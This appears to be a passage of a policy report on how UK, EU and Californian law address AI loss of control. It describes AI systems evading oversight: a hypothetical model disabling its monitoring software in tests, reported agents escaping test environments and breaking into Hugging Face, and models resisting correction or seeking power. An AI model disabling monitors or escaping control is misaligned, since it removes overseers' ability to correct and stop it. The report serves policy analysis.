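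This is Russell's own account of what officials concluded, and he was arguing for stricter rules when he gave it. The published policy is easier to check. The 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out principles for regulating the uses of AI but not the technology itself, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields. A medical regulator could judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe for patients, but no regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model that a company is still training. Russell said ministers were treating AI like car manufacturing. If anything, he understated his case, because a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model.

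The government's February 2024 guidance to regulators comes closer to his concern. It states that it is "vital to be able to intervene" in a system's operations and potentially interrupt them, however safe or autonomous the system is. But the principles have no statutory force, and the guidance does not address whether a system might have a reason to prevent the interruption.

### The argument in a government discussion paper

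*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government first published for the summit in October 2023, sets out the reasoning much more fully. Eight experts reviewed it, including Bengio and Narayanan, who doubts that control is as fragile as Russell thinks. Russell was not a reviewer. According to a disclaimer, the paper represents neither government policy nor the reviewers' views.

The government describes two ways of losing control. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until the economy depends on it and taking control back becomes costly and risky. Russell's later scenario of AI systems holding people to ransom depends on the same kind of cost. In the second, AI systems themselves act to reduce human control. A system would need the ability to succeed against countermeasures and also a disposition to try. Someone might give it that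 disposition deliberately, but the paper also explains how it could arise by accident:

1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system does not pursue unintended goals.
2. Having less human control would help with many of those goals.
3. Future systems may consistently take actions that advance their goals.
4. Such a system might therefore act to reduce human control without any instruction to do so.

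This is very nearly the control argument. Elsewhere the paper includes Russell's reason for the first step, that people generally cannot fully express complex goals in code.

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) gives Russell little credit for the argument. It cites Bostrom for the second step and more recent work by Richard Ngo and Joseph Carlsmith for the third and fourth. It cites Russell only for his opinion, in a footnote to a sentence about disagreement among researchers, as an example of those who think this scenario is the default result of the way AI is developing. The linguist Emily Bender represents the sceptics. In the original PDF, the footnote links to a news article from Russell's university rather than to his book or research.

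The loss-of-control section ends by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The government says a catastrophe would require AI systems to control something with large effects, such as military or financial systems. Experts also disagreed about nearly every earlier step. In some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035, but at most about a fifth of those invited had replied. The government thought that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within 20 years. Some critics argued that the subject distracted from harm AI was already doing.

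Part of that dispute is now out of date. In 2023 the government wrote that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops, but that hardly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. People still disagree about whether such systems could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

The government concluded that the risks needed more research, regardless of how likely they were, and it proposed no new rules for developers.

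### What states signed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries agreed a declaration at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, warning of substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these issues arose partly because people do not fully understand the systems' capabilities and so find it hard to predict them. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks better and work out how to address them.

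States that signed the declaration accepted its description of the problem and agreed that studying it was urgent, but took on no legal obligation to test, license or stop any AI system. The House of Lords Library counts such declarations among the "non-statutory principles" that Britain has adopted.

The declaration's explanation is also less specific than Russell's. It is that people do not fully understand AI, which might lead to any kind of failure, whereas Russell predicts that AI will resist correction. Governments could agree that they did not understand AI without accepting his prediction.

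Britain also signed the declaration from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, which reaffirmed the safety commitments and supported an international code of conduct for developers. Labour was in power by the Paris summit of February 2025, and the government declined to sign that summit's statement, which dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability.

### An institute that tests by agreement

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce on foundation models that ministers had announced before Russell complained in May, so his complaint can't have prompted the taskforce. Many others were giving similar warnings. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction from AI, and the discussion paper cites it.

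The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, including those that might help a system escape human control, and two of its teams work more directly on loss of control.

The control team designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them. In one type of procedure, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check. Because this could work even if nobody knows what the model is trying to achieve, it is closer to the external safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend than to Russell's proposal to redesign the machine's objective.

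The alignment team's aim is nearer to Russell's. It funds research on how to train AI systems to follow human intentions, and looks for methods that need little or no human supervision so they can be used at scale. Its main programme will distribute up to £15 million, a tiny fraction of the private investment that Russell had described to the US Senate.

By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. A minister told the House of Lords that it tests them against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", according to Westminster Brief. These have less force than the red lines Russell proposed in Washington, because the institute has no legal power to stop a release. It can report its findings to a company, and ministers say that companies have strengthened their safeguards as a result.

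The institute also depends on companies for access to their models. It had two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. A minister said in Parliament that only a handful of organisations did (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This early access is valuable, but no law requires companies to provide it.

The institute has come to describe the danger more firmly than the 2023 discussion paper did. In December 2025 it wrote that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". It also reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. Nobody knows how quickly these capabilities will develop or whether systems would use them to evade control.

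### MI5 and a plan for emergencies

In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of the domestic security service MI5, warned in his annual speech on threats to the country of potential future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film, and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

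McCallum's point about intention is compatible with Russell's argument, but he gave no reason why a system would evade control and did not name Russell in the passage. His speech mattered mainly because he was the head of MI5. When a peer repeats a warning from MI5, it is harder to dismiss the concern as an idea taken from films.

That December, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered a parliamentary question about McCallum's warning. He wrote in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously and that it "warrants close attention", which is weaker than a promise to act.

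The government had by then commissioned a report from RAND Europe, a branch of the American research organisation RAND, on how to prepare for an emergency in which people lose control of AI. The report came out in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, it recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on how to detect it. It also recommends that developers prepare ways to contain an incident quickly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

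Emergency planning prepares for the possibility that preventive measures, such as those Russell proposed in Washington, may fail. It is useful against AI failures that people can interrupt, but offers much less protection from a system that has already made itself hard to stop.

### Who cites Russell in the House of Lords

On 15 June 2023, Russell was the only witness at a session of the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, attended as members and could question him. Both have since taken up the subject of loss of control.

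Fairfax opened a debate on 8 January 2026 by quoting McCallum's warning. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it (Hansard, 2026). He said that machines more intelligent than people would not let anyone pull out the plug, and recommended the film *Ex Machina*. He did not mention Russell, and traced his interest to a book called *The Silicon Idol*. He said he had first spoken about the danger in his twenties, so his concern clearly did not originate with Russell.

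He had help with his speech from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Other peers thanked it for support or briefings. Its proposals also include licences for advanced AI, a ban on dangerous capabilities and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment. Russell had asked the US Congress for much the same measures in 2023. ControlAI may not have taken these ideas from him, since licensing and safety tests are common in other industries, but peers can support most of his programme without having read him.

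Clement-Jones was the only speaker to name Russell in that debate, on 8 January, and in a second one on 29 January about an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the first, he described the control problem as Russell does and repeated Russell's out-of-office joke, as Blumenthal had in Washington. In the second, recorded in Hansard (2026), he used the argument against the government's policy of regulating how people use AI, sector by sector. He said this approach would fail once a system was more intelligent than its regulators, because they would no longer control it at all.

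Other peers preferred different authorities. Four speakers in each debate quoted or cited senior people at Anthropic, and several cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner whose research helped make modern AI possible. An executive's admission that his own product might be dangerous is probably more striking than the same warning from a professor who has given it for years.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, gave the clearest account of the reasoning on 29 January. Unlike others who made the control argument in Parliament, he did not mention Russell. He explained that a system might learn that resources, influence and "protection from shutdown" would help it achieve its long-term goals.

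It also contains objections. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, argued in the first debate that AI would evade control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible", not because it had suddenly become clever. She was more worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers, and cited a £240 million defence contract the government had just awarded the data company Palantir. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party talked about power cuts instead of human-level AI, which she thought was heavily hyped.

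In the second debate Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted the danger but opposed a moratorium that only some countries observed. He thought superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. He wanted research into "kill switches" that Britain could offer to the world. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested that the government instead consult on giving the AI Security Institute a statutory basis and compelling companies to open their models for testing. This would be a much smaller change than ControlAI wants, but it would legally require companies to cooperate with testing, the institute's main activity.

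### The bill that has not appeared

Labour's promise has changed shape several times:

- **June 2024:** The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, reaffirmed it in July.
- **January 2025:** The government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on a bill.
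- **March 2025:** A minister said that a public consultation would begin "in due course".
- **June 2025:** The Guardian reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session.
- **December 2025:** Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".
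- **January 2026:** Ministers told the Lords that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and would not speculate about further legislation.

Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, said he personally thought a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult. The manifesto had promised rules for a handful of companies, so his objection, though reasonable for a comprehensive bill, doesn't apply to it. Clement-Jones asked him whether regulating use gave the developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

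The narrow promise also best suited the argument about loss of control. If the danger comes from a few very capable models, and may arise before anyone uses them, the law needs to cover the companies that build them. A bill that also dealt with copyright, chatbots and discrimination would take longer to agree and might include little about control.

Pressure for a broad bill has continued. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held an inquiry into the regulation of AI. In December 2025 it heard from Roman Yampolskiy, who is well known for arguing that people could not control a superintelligence. On 14 September 2026 the committee called for a single regulator and a comprehensive AI bill to address "severe human rights risks". The government's update on AI, issued a week earlier, had listed no bill on frontier models.

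### Why an institute came before a law

The simplest reason is that an institute was easier to create than a law. Sunak could launch one at a summit without a vote in Parliament, and it could start work with companies' voluntary cooperation. A law has to define which models it covers, what their developers must do and who decides whether they have complied. Russell had acknowledged this drafting problem in his Senate testimony.

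Uncertainty is also a reason to do research and, at least in ministers' view, a reason not to legislate. The government wants evidence of danger before it restricts developers. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), it replied to a question about superintelligence by saying that people still debate what it is and whether anyone can achieve it. Leong warned that without a shared scientific understanding the government might underreact to threats or restrict innovation too much. Russell draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and wants evidence of safety before developers proceed. He told The Times that if researchers cannot say how people would keep power over more capable machines, they should "stop doing the research".

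Economic policy probably matters as well. Leong acknowledged that American companies provide most of today's frontier models, and the government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI to secure access to their models. It is also trying to attract data centres and has put about £500 million into a unit that supports British AI firms. Ministers have not said that a law would drive companies away or end the institute's early access to models. But Baroness Lloyd, the minister in the second debate, called close collaboration with the companies the best way to proceed, and she would have reason to be careful with a relationship the institute relies on.

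The institute may have made a law seem less urgent. In both January debates, ministers answered calls for legislation by describing the institute's work. This evidence is not conclusive, because Parliament also needs the institute's expertise to write sensible requirements, and a government without an institute might have done nothing.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, pointed out in the first debate that the institute studies how AI models behave, but nobody has the job of deciding how they should. She held up Mary Warnock's inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology in the early 1980s as the example to follow. At a time when scientists could keep a human embryo alive for only about two days, Warnock proposed that they should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, and that rule has lasted 40 years.

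Warnock's 14-day rule is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a limit on AI before dangerous AI exists. But 14 days is easy to define and fairly easy to check, and nobody has an equivalent measure for a machine that would resist correction. The rule also applied only to laboratories in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are in other countries.

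## Loss of control in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU to assess and reduce the models' large-scale risks. The EU counts loss of control among these risks. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, did not include this duty, although it did require some AI systems to have a stop button.

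### The stop button came first

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by use and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or helps to run a medical device. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the person in charge must be able to:

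- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These ideas predate the public alarm about chatbots. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission put human oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the group's checklist for developers included a question about whether they had a stop button. The Commission's draft of April 2021 also included a stop button, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators later added the words about a safe state, which make sense for machinery because a surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation may do more harm than one that finishes.

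Article 14 deals mostly with the person overseeing the system. In the off-switch game, a robot has reason to defer to a human only if the human judges well enough, and Article 14 is meant to improve that judgement. It does not address the machine's reasons for accepting correction because it assumes that a system will stop when someone presses the button, which is a safe assumption for software that ranks CVs.

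The case for the original rules did include some worry about autonomy. In a set of slides titled *The AI Act*, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, lists as one problem that a system can alter its initial algorithm or deviate from an expert's instructions. But this concern is about unpredictable software and involves no claim that a more capable system would resist correction.

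The stop-button rule does not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, cites delays in technical standards as one reason. As a result, the newer duty on highly capable models applies before the older stop-button rule.

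### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 draft regulated AI by its intended purpose, so it contained few rules suited to a model that can write poetry, code and legal advice. Member states began to fill this gap in November 2021. The position they agreed in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. It left the details to the Commission.

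The Parliament's June 2023 version went further and would have required developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, whatever the models' eventual use. Foundation models are the large models on which other products rely.

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Twelve members of the European Parliament, including its two lead negotiators on the Act, replied with their own letter in April. They found parts of the pause letter too alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for it. Their reply is the best evidence that a text Russell signed affected the Act. It is far from conclusive, because member states had started working on rules for general-purpose AI well before the pause letter, and by April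 legislators already knew about ChatGPT.

More than 50 other researchers signed an April 2023 paper from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, which called for the same models to be covered because of existing harms such as bias. A legislator could therefore vote for rules on foundation models without considering whether machines might resist shutdown.

Companies lobbied against the rules throughout. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, and more than 150 executives of European companies signed a letter against the Parliament's version in June 2023. The most serious challenge came that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of Europe's few developers of large models, had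 been pressing their governments to oppose binding rules.

Under a compromise that negotiators reached in December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and developers of models that posed "systemic risk" would also have binding safety duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Companies could show compliance by following a code of practice, which kept part of what the three governments had wanted.

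### A recital assembled from diplomatic texts

The Act's clearest reference to the control problem is in Recital 110. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists dangers that "international approaches" have singled out, beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed five weeks before the December deal, contains the identical phrase.

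The drafters left out the declaration's explanation that people do not fully understand the models, and gave no specific reason instead. The recital does say that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, and it mentions autonomy and access to tools as factors. The argument about loss of control includes this claim, but the recital applies it to every systemic risk, including disinformation.

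Recital 110 also mentions models that make copies of themselves or train other models. Self-replication was one of the red lines Russell proposed to the US Senate, but the Act's wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published two days before the Bletchley summit. The White House's voluntary commitments had already mentioned self-replication four days before Russell testified. Researchers' warnings seem to have reached European law through several groups of officials who drew on one another's texts.

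The Commission's leadership knew of the warnings. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the Parliament a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Russell had also signed. She was more cautious at Bletchley, where she said she did not know how close anyone was to machines that can reason (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*).

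Article 55 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the binding rules for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 does not mention control, but the code of practice sets out what a company has to do about it.

### What the Code adds

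The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. Nine months later, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Code was a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Russell, who had testified beside him in Washington, was not a chair or vice-chair.

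The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

The Code is much closer to Russell's argument than the recital is, because it includes the behaviours he predicts, resistance to correction and the pursuit of power. It does not explain why a model would behave in these ways. A compliance manual hardly needs that explanation, but a company that understood it would probably design better tests.

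According to CSET, every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list appears in an appendix to the Code (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). A company may conclude that its model poses little danger of escaping control, but it must assess that danger first.

### One model, step by step

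Suppose a company that has signed the Code has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The law presumes that Heron poses systemic risk, so the company needs a written framework explaining how it will manage such risks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published a sample, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which covers all four risks that the Code requires companies to address.

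To identify risks, the company has to describe how each one could come about. For loss of control, it might imagine Heron working as an agent on a long programming task. Someone ends the task early, and Heron disables its monitoring software so that it can finish the work.

**Analyse.** The company must then test what Heron can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and access would allow. It runs Heron in 1,000 simulated offices where disabling the monitor would help Heron finish, and Heron disables it in 12. The company also estimates how likely the real event is and how much damage it would do. With some exceptions, it must bring in outside evaluators.

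To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the result with a limit it set in advance. If the limit was one in 1,000, Heron fails, and under the Code the company cannot release it until the risk is acceptable.

The company retrains Heron, restricts its access to the network and adds a second monitor that Heron cannot reach. In another 1,000 tests, Heron never disables the first monitor. At the usual 95% level of confidence, no failures in 1,000 independent tests is still compatible with a true failure rate of about three in 1,000. The company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that it had met its limit. Even those would prove little if Heron could detect that the offices were simulated.

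Before releasing a model, the company sends a report on the model's risks and what it did about them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the company must also report serious incidents after release, within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as such a breach.

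The decision is the weakest step because each company chooses its own limit. A company has to justify its choice to the AI Office, but a rival could choose a limit ten times higher, and neither needs the office's approval to release a model. Russell wanted developers to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe, whereas the Code has developers judge this themselves, write down their reasoning and show it to the regulator.

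The reporting deadlines also depend on harm. If Heron disabled its monitor and an engineer noticed before it did any damage, neither deadline would apply, although a regulator would want this kind of warning.

### Resistance to the Code

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Some of the difference is due to editing, so the count is a poor measure of the concessions companies won.

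Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called in September for a pause on the high-risk rules. Euronews (2025) reported that more than 50 organisations had warned against any delay or reopening of the law. The companies and Draghi got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but the EU kept to its timetable for the most capable models.

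### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself. It can also require developers to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Compulsory withdrawal was Russell's priority in Washington, but the European power is less automatic than the one he proposed because the Commission must first decide that the risk justifies withdrawal.

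The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that deal with the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that questions about safety went to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright went to about 20 companies.

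On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the office asked because, although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies did not know what their agents were doing. This is a basic problem for any law that relies on self-reporting, since a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed.

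The Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control in October and then contributed to the questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's list of the panel's 60 members includes Bengio; Charlotte Stix, the lead author of Apollo's study of loss of control; and Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate under Russell at Berkeley. Russell is not a member. The Commission calls the escapes "loss-of-control incidents", which fits the Code's definition better than the International AI Safety Report's, because people regained control.

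### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An unnamed official gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during the test but do apply once a model gets out and affects the market, as happened at Hugging Face.

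The text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. But the exemption is clearly worded, and a company could reasonably argue that a model it has never released is not yet on the market, even if its agents have escaped. The Commission might avoid this problem by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly, an approach that people familiar with the matter described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. No court has ruled on the question. If the companies are right, the EU's duty to manage loss of control begins too late for a system that becomes dangerous before its release.

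The AI Office employs about 125 people for all its work, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. According to The New Indian Express, the office waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, while Britain's institute had the model before its release. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute.

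The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers. It had not yet fined either company over the escapes.

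## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to be able to shut them down. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both bills. Between the veto and the signing, experts whom Newsom had commissioned published a report, and legislative staff compared its recommendations with SB 53's provisions. The link between expert advice and a statute is rarely this clear, although little of this advice can be traced to Russell.

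### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from that June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model, which meant that no existing model met it.

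The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and auditing standards.

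This was closer to Russell's demand for proof of safety before release than anything in the federal bills. The developer would still have been the first to judge its own model, but it could have broken the law by judging wrongly.

The shutdown duty also resembled one of Russell's proposals. In the June version, a full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Companies that run large computing clusters would have needed to be able to do the same for any customer training a covered model. Open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, so the committee excluded those copies. In its analysis, the committee assured them that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch", which was almost exactly what Russell had asked the Senate to require six months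 earlier.

The committee also clarified that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. This partly addresses the worry that a capable machine would disable its own switch, since cutting power to a data centre doesn't require the model to carry out a shutdown command. Cutting the power wouldn't stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The list of critical harms included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting autonomously, if its conduct would be a serious or violent felony when done by a person, but it did not mention loss of control by name. The committee's analysis did, presenting the bill as a way to oversee AI given the risk of a loss of control that might end in human extinction. That wording came from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies.

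### Who supported it and who objected

The analysis names Russell as a signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Bengio and Hinton as signatories of the statement on extinction risk. Neither document endorsed a particular law. In August 2024, however, all three and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed a public letter supporting SB 1047.

In 2018, California's legislators passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others had drawn up the year before. The principles include keeping AI under human control, but the resolution imposed no duties on developers.

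The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 1047. The chamber of commerce argued that developers might be liable for uses of a model that they could not foresee or block, and that the shutdown duty would discourage open-source releases. It also found a flaw in an early version, which exempted developers from most of the duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. At that stage there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption.

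Researchers were divided as well. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, publicly opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm open-source development and university research. Legislators passed it anyway in late August.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

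He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that California might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

Size was probably not Newsom's main objection, because he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and applies its heavier duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A small developer of a dangerous model would have fewer obligations under SB 53 than under the bill he had vetoed. The more important difference between the bills is probably how much each one required of developers.

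### What SB 53 requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out its definition of a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things. It might give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. The last possibility is:

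> "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

The word "evading" is closer to Russell's argument than the "issues of control" in the EU's recital, because it implies that the model does something to escape. The statute gives no reason why a model would do this. Evasion counts only if the damage is also enormous.

Companies above the revenue threshold must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year;
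- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

Smaller developers whose models meet the computing threshold need to publish only basic information about each model, such as its intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

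The law sets no safety standard. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, writes it down and can then be penalized for breaking its own rules. A company that commits to more precautions therefore has more rules it could break than one that promises little.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The incident rules cover only four kinds of event. "Loss of control" and the theft of a model's weights are each reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is also reportable. A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

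OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would not qualify as loss of control under the California law. The law also covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to make them do so. That exception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. But the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

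SB 1047 would have made that conclusion harder to reach. In its June version, reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. An earlier version of SB 53 also had a broader definition, but its sponsors responded to opponents by narrowing several categories to cases of actual harm.

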